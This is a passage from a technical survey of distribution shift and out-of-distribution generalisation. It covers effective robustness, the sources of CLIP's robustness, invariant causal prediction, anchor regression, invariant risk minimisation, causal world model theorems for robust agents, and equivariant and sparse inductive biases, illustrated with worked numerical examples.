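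Camelyon17 is a more worrying exception. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did little to reduce this range. The new hospital's 85,054 test images come from only ten slides, which might explain some of the spread. The linear trend also broke down when Miller and colleagues built CIFAR test sets from altered copies of a few photographs. Whatever the cause, accuracy on the familiar hospitals would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for the new one.

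In-distribution test scores can be misleading. An earlier version of the wildlife dataset, for example, had photographs from the same burst in both the training and test sets. Pretrained networks all scored highly on the familiar cameras, probably because they had trained on near-copies of the test images, but their scores on new cameras varied widely.

Adversarial perturbations don't follow the line either, since ordinary training gives little protection against them however accurate the model is. Researchers later found datasets where the line slopes downwards.

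### Effective robustness

If out-of-distribution accuracy usually rises with in-distribution accuracy, a method can look robust just because it produces better models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that corrects for this. They fit a curve β to the results of ordinary models, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with in-distribution accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

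ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

Taori and colleagues give the example of two models. Model A scores 80% in distribution and 75% under a shift, and model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% in distribution score 64% under the shift, and those with 90% score 80%. (These baseline figures are hypothetical.)

| | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
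|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 64% | +11 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 80% | −4 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate than Model A under the shift, but it does worse than expected from its in-distribution accuracy, while Model A does much better than expected from its own.

A method can score high without being useful, though. If someone produced model A by applying a robustness method to an ordinary model that scored 90% and 80%, the method lowered accuracy by 5 points under the shift it was meant to help with. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method.

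The two measures gave opposite results for adversarial training. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. They did better on the altered frames than their overall accuracy would predict, but still got fewer of them right than ordinary networks did.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, many of which used techniques intended to make them robust. Most of the techniques gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning shifts between sets of unmodified images. Effective robustness to artificial changes was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a natural shift, with a correlation of only 0.24 for image corruptions such as blur and noise and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. These results count against the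 idea that robustness is one general quality that any good method increases. However, they show only that gains did not carry over, not that there is a strict trade-off.

Some of the same techniques did help under a different natural shift. Combining two augmentation methods gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

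Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped under several natural shifts. But it added at most about 2 points on newly collected photographs, and one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. More data of the same kind did not help, since models trained on random fractions of ImageNet stayed on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift.

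### What explained CLIP's robustness

CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, brought much larger gains. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP lost only 6. It differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

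They ruled out training set size as the explanation because of the earlier finding that random subsets leave effective robustness unchanged. To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and text with CLIP's method, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. Both followed roughly the same line, so learning from captions had added no robustness.

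They then used a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They pretrained a network on the photographs alone, and used the captions only to find class names for about a ninth of them. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training. Its effective robustness was similar, although it had no language model.

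Another candidate was the wording of the prompts that CLIP uses to name classes. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering the model's accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. The last candidate was the contrastive loss, which rewards CLIP for matching each image with its own caption. Other contrastive methods gave little or no robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

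### Variety or familiarity

A varied training set might improve out-of-distribution generalisation by teaching a model to ignore style in general. But it might instead help only because it contains the styles that appear in the test, in which case the improvement isn't out-of-distribution generalisation.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that familiarity explained a significant part of CLIP's performance. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and applied it to LAION-200M, which has about 200 million web images. At least 7.9% were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. For the original CLIP, a test on sketches was therefore closer to low-data drift than to diversity shift.

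Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two explanations by leaving the test style out of training. They trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size but different mixtures of styles, then tested each model on sketches of the same classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
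| Photographs and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| As above, plus sketches of other tested classes | 28.1% |
| As above, plus sketches of the same classes | 44.3% |

Variety alone raised accuracy by 10.6 points, or 43% of the gap between the first and last rows. The rest of the gain came only when the training data included sketches. These models trained on far fewer images than the original CLIP, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

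The drop from 30.1% to 28.1% is a small example of extra data hurting accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the extra data had taught the network a spurious correlation, namely that every sketch shows one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they instead used sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. That is 70% of the way from the first row of the table to the last, so only about 30% of the possible gain required sketches of the same classes as the test images.

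They also found that variety failed for Quickdraw, a style of very simple line drawings. A model trained on drawings of some classes recognised 50.7% of new drawings of those classes but only 1.7% of drawings of other classes. Inside the network, these drawings shared fewer features and connections with other styles than those styles shared with each other. Pretraining on varied data may therefore help only when the new inputs resemble the old ones enough for the network to process them the same way.

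Kempf and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers also became more robust when trained on more styles, but that CLIP did consistently better than classifiers trained on the same styles. They suggest that richer captions may be the reason, so language may matter more than the experiments by Fang and colleagues indicated.

### Small losses and unfamiliar shifts

Supporters of general methods can accept that a good method sometimes does harm. Kempf and colleagues found that adding certain styles slightly lowered accuracy on the test style, even though variety helped overall. A method that gains 10 points under most shifts and loses 2 under one has a strict trade-off, but most users would still want it.

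The evidence also does not extend to every future shift. Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to particular shifts, such as from CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version of it, and to models trained by ERM on the original data. In these cases they expect the line to predict shifted accuracy to within one percentage point. Taori and colleagues warn that their tests cover only a small number of natural shifts, and that a model that performed well under all of them could still fail under others.

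Testing models on unfamiliar shifts has become harder because web-scale training data already contain blur, noise and most other common corruptions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. Across 58 vision models, average accuracy was much lower than on the older corruptions, and the differences between models were larger. Part of the drop was deliberate, because Li and colleagues made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard vision model could only guess. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, which suggests that some of what they learned carries over to images unlike those in their training data.

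## The case for building on causal structure

The evidence for general methods comes from shifts that researchers have tested. Supporters of causal methods want a guarantee that also covers untested shifts, and they get one by assuming that only certain parts of a system can change. If a stable mechanism produces an outcome from its direct causes, a predictor that uses only those causes will have the same error when other parts of the system change.

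*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) gives the intuition for building on causal structure. A causal mechanism is a property of the physical world, so it should not depend on what we feed into it. The relation between the target Y and one of its effects is less dependable. For example, a high temperature predicts infection until patients start taking a drug that lowers their temperature.

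### A cause, an outcome and an effect

Suppose a model has to predict Y, the damage to a worker's lungs. It can use C, the amount of dust in the air at work, which causes the damage, and S, the score a scanner gives for the damage. With each quantity measured from its average,

Y = C + U

S = Y + N

U is everything else that affects the lungs, and N is the scanner's measurement error. Both have variance 1 in training, and they are independent of C and of each other.

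Predicting Y from C alone leaves an error of U, so the mean squared error is 1. Linear regression on both features predicts ½C + ½S, which leaves an error of ½U − ½N and a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Using the scanner therefore halves the mean squared error in training.

If the hospital replaces the scanner, the variance of N changes from 1 to v. The rule that uses only C still has an error of 1, while the combined rule has an error of 0.25 + 0.25v. The combined rule is therefore better below v = 3 and worse above it. With a precise scanner (v = 0.25) its error is 0.31, and with a very noisy one (v = 9) it is 2.5.

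Dropping S is therefore a strict trade-off, measured in squared error rather than accuracy. The causal rule is still subject to this trade-off, but it has the advantage that no change of scanner can raise its error above 1.

### Finding causes by testing for invariance

Users rarely know the causal structure in advance. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduces invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for this structure in data from several domains. For every subset of the features, it tests whether one regression model fits all domains with the same weights and the same distribution of errors. It keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

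Suppose the lung data come from two factories. C has variance 1 in the first and 2 in the second, and v is 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

| Features used | Weights, first factory | Weights, second factory | Error, first factory | Error, second factory | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 3 | No |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.71 | No |
| C and S | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | No |

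Given enough data, only C passes, so the method correctly identifies it as a cause. If C had the same variance in both factories, the empty subset would also pass, because Y would have the same distribution in both. The method would then identify no causes, because no feature appears in both passing subsets.

This caution gives the method its guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that all the features the method selects are direct causes of Y. The true set of causes is one of the subsets tested, so if it passes, any feature shared by all the passing subsets must belong to it. The user does not need to know what differs between the domains, but has to assume that nothing has interfered with Y itself. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

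Identifying all the causes of Y takes more varied data. Peters and colleagues prove that it is possible in a linear system with normally distributed noise if there is a separate experiment on every variable other than Y. One experiment can be enough in favourable cases, such as when it intervenes on a cause of Y that all the other causes directly influence. Experiments on the effects of Y only rule out those effects as causes.

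The number of subsets is another limitation. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and 30 have more than a billion. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, whose method also searches subsets, completed a full search in 1.57 seconds with ten features but could not complete one with 30. They therefore had to use shortcuts, such as adding or removing one feature at a time, which might miss the right subset.

### The worst-case guarantee

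Peters and colleagues wanted to discover causes, while Rojas-Carulla and colleagues wanted to predict well in a new domain. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- There is a subset of the features, the invariant set, for which the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every training domain.
- The same distribution holds in the test domain.
- Y is a linear function of those features plus independent noise.

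Let 𝒫 be the set of test distributions that satisfy the second assumption. (The theorem also requires them to have densities of a suitable kind.) The regression that uses only the invariant set then minimises

the largest value, over all P in 𝒫, of E_P[(Y − prediction)²]

No other linear rule has a smaller worst-case error. A more general version drops the linearity assumption and covers all continuous prediction functions.

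The lung example shows how the proof works. We can take any test distribution in 𝒫 and shuffle the scanner scores among the workers. The scores keep their overall distribution but no longer carry information about Y. The relation between C and Y is unchanged, so the new distribution is also in 𝒫. No rule can beat the best prediction from C on this distribution, which has an error of 1, so every rule has a worst-case error of at least 1. The C rule's error never exceeds 1, while the combined rule's error rises to 2 after the shuffle if C has variance 1.

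The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which nobody can test on training data. Suppose the workers start wearing masks that block all the dust, so that Y = U. The C rule's error doubles to 2, because it still predicts damage from dust that no longer reaches the lungs. The combined rule's error rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because the scanner still measures the damage. So an effect can be the safer feature when the mechanism that produces Y changes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, but believe that any useful guarantee for an unseen domain requires an assumption of this type. Their view is consistent with the no-free-lunch results.

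The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a user may care more about the average. Suppose future scanners differ in scale, so that S = gY + N, where g has mean 1 and standard deviation s. If C has variance 1, the combined rule's average error is 0.5 + 0.5s², which is lower than the C rule's when s is below 1. For rules trained on several domains, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the invariant rule is at least as good on average as regression on the pooled data if g varies around zero. If g varies around another value, they can guarantee this only when the variation is large enough.

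Their practical method is less conservative than invariant causal prediction. Among the subsets that pass the invariance test, it chooses the one with the lowest validation error. If all training domains are alike, invariant causal prediction identifies no causes, but this method uses every feature. It can therefore exclude the scanner only if scanners differed across the training domains.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. They had 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples in which one gene had been deleted. The task was to predict a target gene's activity from that of ten other genes after one of those ten was deleted. In 39 cases the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and regression on the pooled data did well. In another 269 the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and pooled regression did badly, while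 predicting the target's average worked comparatively well. The invariant method gave reasonable predictions in both groups.

This is good evidence that an invariance test can remove misleading features when the shift is a direct intervention on one of them. But the researchers chose the 269 cases for their strong correlations to make the test harder, so the results don't show how often pooling fails in ordinary use. On a dataset about schools, their method did no better or worse than pooling. They thought this might be because the domains differed too little.

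Many tasks also have few features that are causes of the outcome. Doctors, for example, diagnose diseases largely from symptoms, which are effects. If the scanner score S were the only feature in the lung example, a rule restricted to causes would have to give every worker the same prediction, with an error of 2. Regression on S would have an error of 0.67 in training, and its error would stay below 2 until v reached 4.

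### A dial between the two rules

Using only causes protects against arbitrarily large changes in the scanner, but a hospital may expect only moderate ones. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed in *Anchor regression* (2018), lets the user choose how much protection to buy. It needs an anchor A, a recorded variable that affects the system without being affected by it, such as which scanner took the image. If r is the prediction error, Y minus the prediction, the loss is

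E[(r − E[r|A])²] + γ E[(E[r|A])²]

The first term measures how much the errors vary among images from the same scanner. The second measures how far each scanner's average error is from zero. (In general, the method replaces E[r|A] with the best linear prediction of r from A, which is equivalent for two scanners.) At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is plain linear regression. Larger values of γ penalise differences between scanners more heavily.

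Suppose half of the training images come from a scanner that reads 0.5 too high and half from one that reads 0.5 too low. These offsets account for 0.25 of the variance of N, and random error for the other 0.75. If b is the weight on S and 1 − b is the weight on C, the loss becomes

(1 − b)² + b²(0.75 + 0.25γ)

and its minimum is at b = 1/(1.75 + 0.25γ). A larger γ therefore moves weight from the scanner score to the cause.

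The value of γ determines which shifts the loss covers. An offset of size m in a new scanner adds b²m² to the squared error, whereas the training offsets add 0.25b². The loss for a given γ is therefore the worst error over all offsets with m² up to 0.25γ, or up to √γ times as large as in training. It also covers extra random noise with a mean square within that limit. In the general theorem, which applies to linear systems, the loss covers shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables, with a mean square up to γ times that seen in training.

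| γ | Weight on S | Offsets covered | Error at offset 0.5 (training) | Error at offset 1.5 | Error at offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | up to 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| 9 | 0.25 | up to 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| 36 | 0.09 | up to 3 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | any | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At an offset of 1.5, plain regression and the causal rule both have an error of 1.00, but the rule for γ = 9 has an error of 0.75. A compromise can therefore beat both extremes if the user knows roughly how large the shift will be.

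The protection covers only the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training. If the two scanners had the same average reading, the second term would be zero and raising γ would change nothing. The rule approaches the causal one as γ grows only because this anchor has no separate effect on Y. An anchor that also changes the lungs directly could lead to a different rule.

### Invariant risk minimisation

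These methods need meaningful features to choose from, such as dust levels or gene activity. In a photograph, the features are pixels, and no subset of pixels causes the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore proposes to learn the features as well.

The method splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the model's average loss in training domain e. The objective is

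minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training domain

The constraint excludes features whose relation to the label varies. If the best use of background colour differs between two sets of cow photographs, no classifier that uses it can be optimal for both. Training must also minimise the loss, because a model that ignores its input can satisfy the constraint while predicting badly.

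Solving this directly would mean finding the best classifier for every representation the training procedure tries. The practical version fixes the classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and penalises any domain where another multiplier would do better:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative is zero when rescaling the predictions slightly would not reduce the loss. With λ = 0 the method is ERM, and larger values put more weight on invariance.

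In the lung example, suppose two equally large training domains have scanner noise of v = 1 and v = 3. The average noise is 2, so ERM gives S a weight of 1/3. Its predictions are too weak in the domain with the better scanner, where the derivative is −2/9, and too strong in the other, where it is +2/9. If nothing else differs between the domains, the only linear rules with zero penalty are to predict zero for everyone or to predict Y from C alone.

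*Invariant Risk Minimization* uses a similar example, with a cause, an outcome and an effect, to explain why several alternatives fail. ERM puts a large weight on the effect because of the proportions of noise in the example's domains. Minimising the worst domain's error has the same problem because, under mild conditions, its solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising a weighted average of the domain errors. Methods that require features to have the same distribution in every domain may discard the cause, because its distribution varies too. The strict test in invariant causal prediction would reject the cause in this example because the outcome's noise level changes between domains, whereas invariant risk minimisation with squared error only needs the average outcome for each value of the cause to stay the same.

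The method's theoretical guarantee is narrower than its intended use. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem assumes that the representation and the classifier are both linear and that the training domains are diverse enough. It does not cover the neural networks that classify photographs, and later work has found cases where the penalty fails for these networks.

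### What robustness to many shifts requires

Causal structure can provide robustness under certain assumptions. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, regardless of its architecture or training.

An agent here is a system that observes some variables and makes a decision whose value depends on the state of the environment. Its regret is the expected value of the best possible decision rule minus that of the rule it uses. A causal model is a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

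The shifts in the theorem are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for instance by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with set probabilities. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect the value of a decision. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ = 0 and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

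An agent's decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient is ill, without seeing any symptoms, and gets one point for a correct guess. Without any shift, 20% of patients are ill. A mixture then makes each patient ill with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. The proportion of ill patients becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 0.375, so an optimal agent switches its guess from healthy to ill at that point. An observer who knows only where the agent switches can calculate the original 20%.

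Repeating the test with another variable fixed, such as whether the patient smokes, shows whether that variable affects the illness. With a regret of up to 0.1, the agent could switch anywhere between about q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, and the observer's estimate would lie between 11% and 27%.

"Large enough" means that the agent has to cope with all mixtures of local interventions on all environment variables, including ones it cannot observe, and that these variables must include every common cause of the others. An image classifier that stays accurate with several new cameras meets only a small part of this condition. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but a less complete model.

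The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment and that the best decision rule depend on the environment's distribution. It allows for rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but never which decision is best on average. But the theorem applies even to agents that are told which shift has occurred. This makes the conclusion stronger, because it also covers agents that cope with unknown shifts, since they could ignore that information if they were given it.

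Knowing the shift also changes which rule is best in the lung example. An agent that knows the scanner's noise variance, v, should give S a weight of 1/(1 + v). Its error is then v/(1 + v), which is 0.2 for a precise scanner with v = 0.25 and 0.9 for a noisy one with v = 9. The fixed rule that uses only C has an error of 1 in both cases, so its regret is 0.8 with the precise scanner. The theorem is therefore not a reason to discard effects. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret decision rule for a known shift. An agent with such a model can change how it uses effects as conditions change, which avoids the trade-off between fixed rules.

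### Later extensions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the approach to agents that take many actions in a row and pursue sequences of goals. They show that the agent's choices reveal the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n goals, and its success probability is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable one, the error in the recovered probability is at most

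√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501. No useful model can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, even if they are optimal.

This result covers more realistic behaviour, but it is less directly relevant to distribution shift. It assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the environment's probabilities stay fixed while the goals vary. The recovered model predicts the outcomes of actions, but it is not necessarily a causal graph of the variables that make up each state.

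Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study how an agent could use a causal model to plan when it doesn't know which shift has occurred. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of state and possible shift, and updates these probabilities after every observation. They prove that the mathematical structure behind standard planning methods still holds under this extra uncertainty. They assume that the causal model is already available. Their earlier paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (2025), extends the theorem of Richens and Everitt to tasks where the agent's decisions affect the environment.

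### Why the theorem gives no training method

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes an agent that is already robust. Its proof shows how to extract a causal model from that agent's decisions, but not how to produce such an agent. The theorem also does not imply that a causal model has to be a separate component of a network, because it concerns only the information contained in the agent's decisions.

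Richens and Everitt point out that training across many domains rewards an agent for learning a causal model but does not guarantee that it will succeed. If the training data are compatible with several causal models, no training method can identify the correct one.

Suppose temperature and infection are correlated in hospital records. Without further assumptions, their joint distribution is not enough to determine which causes the other. Now suppose a drug sets every patient's temperature to normal, whatever the cause of the fever. If infection causes fever, the drug will not change how likely patients are to be infected, but if a high temperature causes infection, it will prevent some infections. An agent trained only on the records cannot tell which prediction is right, so it needs data from an experiment or another domain, or an assumption about the mechanism.

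## The case for choosing inductive biases to fit the task

Causal methods assume that the mechanism behind the label won't change, but designers can build many other assumptions into a learner. The fourth view is that designers should choose these assumptions explicitly for each task, to match the regularities they expect to survive the shift. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) start from the no-free-lunch results. Since no learner can generalise without some preference between rules, they want to identify the preferences that suit the world as people deal with it.

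A designer can express a preference through the network's architecture, a penalty in the loss, data augmentation or pretraining. Goyal and Bengio compare a built-in preference to extra training data. For example, a network that treats a digit the same way wherever it appears in the picture does not need training images of it in every position. A good preference may therefore matter less when data are plentiful, and they suggest testing preferences where the learner gets only a few examples from the new distribution. They also point out that some preferences are unintended side effects.

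### Symmetry built into the architecture

Convolution is the most familiar built-in bias. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the picture and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. A 3×3 filter uses the same nine weights at every position, whereas a layer that connected each pixel of a 28×28 picture to each of 784 outputs would need 614,656 separate weights.

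Because the weights are shared, moving a digit five pixels to the right moves the filter's responses five pixels to the right. This property is called equivariance. For a function f and a transformation g, such as a shift or a rotation,

f(gx) = g f(x)

Invariance is the special case f(gx) = f(x), in which transforming the input doesn't change the output. A classifier's final output should usually be invariant, because moving a 7 within an image doesn't change its label.

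Ordinary convolution does nothing comparable for rotations. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended it to handle them. In the simplest version, the layer applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. Suppose the four responses to a small pattern are 5, 1, 0 and 2. Rotating the picture by a quarter turn only reorders them, say to 2, 5, 1 and 0. The largest is still 5, so a network that ends by taking the largest response is invariant to quarter turns.

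If the labels don't depend on orientation, this gives a guarantee under a diversity shift. A network trained only on upright pictures has exactly the same accuracy when the pictures are given a quarter turn. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, mention that satellite and biomedical images have no preferred orientation. They also note that on a grid of square pixels the symmetry is exact only for quarter turns and mirror flips, and approximate for other angles.

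Weiler and Cesa compared 57 networks on small digit datasets. On randomly rotated and reflected digits, all the equivariant networks in one comparison had lower error than an ordinary convolutional network. Accuracy stopped improving once the networks were equivariant to around 8 to 12 orientations. Every network had trained on digits from the same distribution as the test digits, so the experiment shows that equivariance helps networks learn more from their data, but it doesn't test whether equivariance protects against a shift.

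### When the symmetry is wrong

A half turn changes a 6 into a 9, so a network that is invariant to half turns must give both the same label, however it is trained.

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the three types of equivariance by comparing an input x with its transformed version gx.

- The symmetry is correct at x if gx also occurs in the data and has the label that the symmetry implies. A 0 is an example, because it is still a 0 after a half turn.
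- It is incorrect if gx occurs but has a different label, as with a 6.
- It is extrinsic if gx never occurs. An upside-down 4 is not a digit that anyone writes.

They also prove a lower bound on the error. An invariant classifier gives one label to each set of inputs that the transformations turn into one another, so the best it can do is pick the most common label in each set. The error is therefore at least

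Σ over sets of [P(set) − P(most common label in the set)]

If a tenth of the digits are 6s and a tenth are 9s, the set containing both contributes 0.2 − 0.1, so the error is at least 10%.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a network that was invariant to all quarter turns and flips.

| Digits | Printed, ordinary network | Printed, invariant network | Handwritten, ordinary network | Handwritten, invariant network |
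|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 94.9% | 63.1% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| 9 | 96.1% | 76.2% | 96.8% | 95.3% |

On printed digits, the invariant network did slightly better than the predicted maximum accuracy of 90%, probably because an upside-down 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. Handwritten 6s and 9s are more distinct, so accuracy on them fell less. But a handwritten 2 flipped vertically looks like a 5, and accuracy on both of those digits fell.

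Their theory and experiments assume that training and test data have the same distribution, but the figures for printed digits imply a strict trade-off under shift. If half of all digits were 6s and 9s, in equal numbers, and accuracy on each digit stayed the same, the ordinary network would be right about 96% of the time and the invariant one about 83%. If someone instead scanned the pages upside down, the invariant network would still score 92.5%, because its outputs don't change. An ordinary network that takes an upside-down 6 for a 9, as most people would, could score at most about 80%.

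Extrinsic symmetry is harder to judge. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) argued that an incorrect symmetry always harms learning, but an extrinsic one may help. Wang and colleagues later found a case where an extrinsic symmetry hurt performance. A simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, in a workspace whose two sides were different shades of grey. An ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time, but a network with left–right symmetry built in succeeded 71.5% of the time, because it could tell the sides apart only by learning the shades.

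The extrinsic case matters most for distribution shift. Here the symmetry determines how the network treats inputs missing from the training data, so it cannot conflict with that data. If those inputs appear after a shift, the symmetry becomes correct or incorrect depending on their labels.

A designer can also build a symmetry into only those layers where it holds. Weiler and Cesa point out that small features of a photograph, such as edges, occur in every orientation, while whole objects are mostly upright. They therefore make a network's early layers equivariant to rotations, and its later layers equivariant only to mirror flips and shifts, or to shifts alone. Putting equivariant layers into established networks raised accuracy on the CIFAR collections and on STL-10, another set of small photographs, without retuning.

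### Modules and sparse dependence

Symmetries describe what happens when someone transforms a whole input. Goyal and Bengio focus more on how the world changes, and propose further biases based on how people seem to reason about unfamiliar situations.

One such inductive bias is modularity. A learner should store its knowledge in separate pieces, each describing one mechanism, so that when one mechanism changes, the other pieces remain usable. Their example is predicting the motion of several balls. Each ball follows the same simple rule on its own, and a prediction has to combine information about several balls only when they collide. A network in which everything interacts all the time has to learn from the data that most of these interactions don't matter.

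A second bias is the assumption that changes are local. Goyal and Bengio observe that people can often explain a change in their surroundings in one sentence, such as "someone locked the door". They take this as evidence that most shifts alter only one or a few variables or mechanisms, if the learner describes the world with suitable variables. For example, a new hospital scanner with different contrast may change every pixel in an image, but if the learner represents contrast as a variable, only that variable has to change.

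The third is sparse dependence, meaning that each variable interacts directly with only a few others. Goyal and Bengio express this with a factor graph, which writes a joint probability as a product of terms:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁(a few variables) × f₂(a few variables) × …

A joint probability table for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,023 free entries. If each variable depends directly on at most two others, the distribution can be described with at most four probabilities per variable, or 40 in total. When the mechanism behind one variable changes, the learner has to re-estimate at most four numbers, so a few examples from the new distribution may be enough.

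These biases could also let a learner handle new combinations of familiar parts, even ones that had zero probability in training. But wrong assumptions would do harm. If an epidemic changes who comes to a hospital, how the staff treat them and which tests they order, a learner that looks for a single changed mechanism will probably draw the wrong conclusion. Goyal and Bengio apply the assumptions only to knowledge that people can put into words, and leave the rest, such as most of perception, to ordinary networks.

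The main difficulty is that a learner given pixels has to discover both the high-level variables and the mechanisms that connect them, and there are very many ways to divide knowledge into modules. Goyal and Bengio accept that it is mostly an open question how to implement these biases efficiently and combine them in one system. Their proposal is therefore a hypothesis about which biases would help, and it has less evidence behind it than convolution does.

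### A preference for rules that use few features

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a guarantee for a simpler kind of sparseness. Each input has n features, and a rule is k-sparse if it uses at most k of them. Feat(h) is the set of features that a rule h uses.

One example is a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. It could learn the rule "look at the animal", or the rule "look at the animal, but swap the answers if the top-left pixel isn't red". The two rules give the same answer on every training photograph but opposite answers on any photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow. The second rule uses an additional feature, so a learner biased towards sparse rules avoids it.

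The main theorem assumes that one k-sparse rule f gives the correct label in both training and test data, and that the training examples are independent. Suppose that the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

C is a constant. The term d measures how flexible rules on k features are, as the size of the largest set of examples that they can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most ε on any test distribution in which the features in

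A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f)

have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change in any way. The proof is short: whether h and f agree depends only on the features in A, so if those keep their distribution, h has the same error as before.

The set A contains at most 2k features, however many the input has. Increasing the number of candidate features from a thousand to a million only doubles the term k log n. The domain adaptation bound in Tian's lecture notes becomes uninformative if a single pixel always changes between training and test, because the two distributions then don't overlap. The sparsity guarantee still applies if neither rule uses that pixel.

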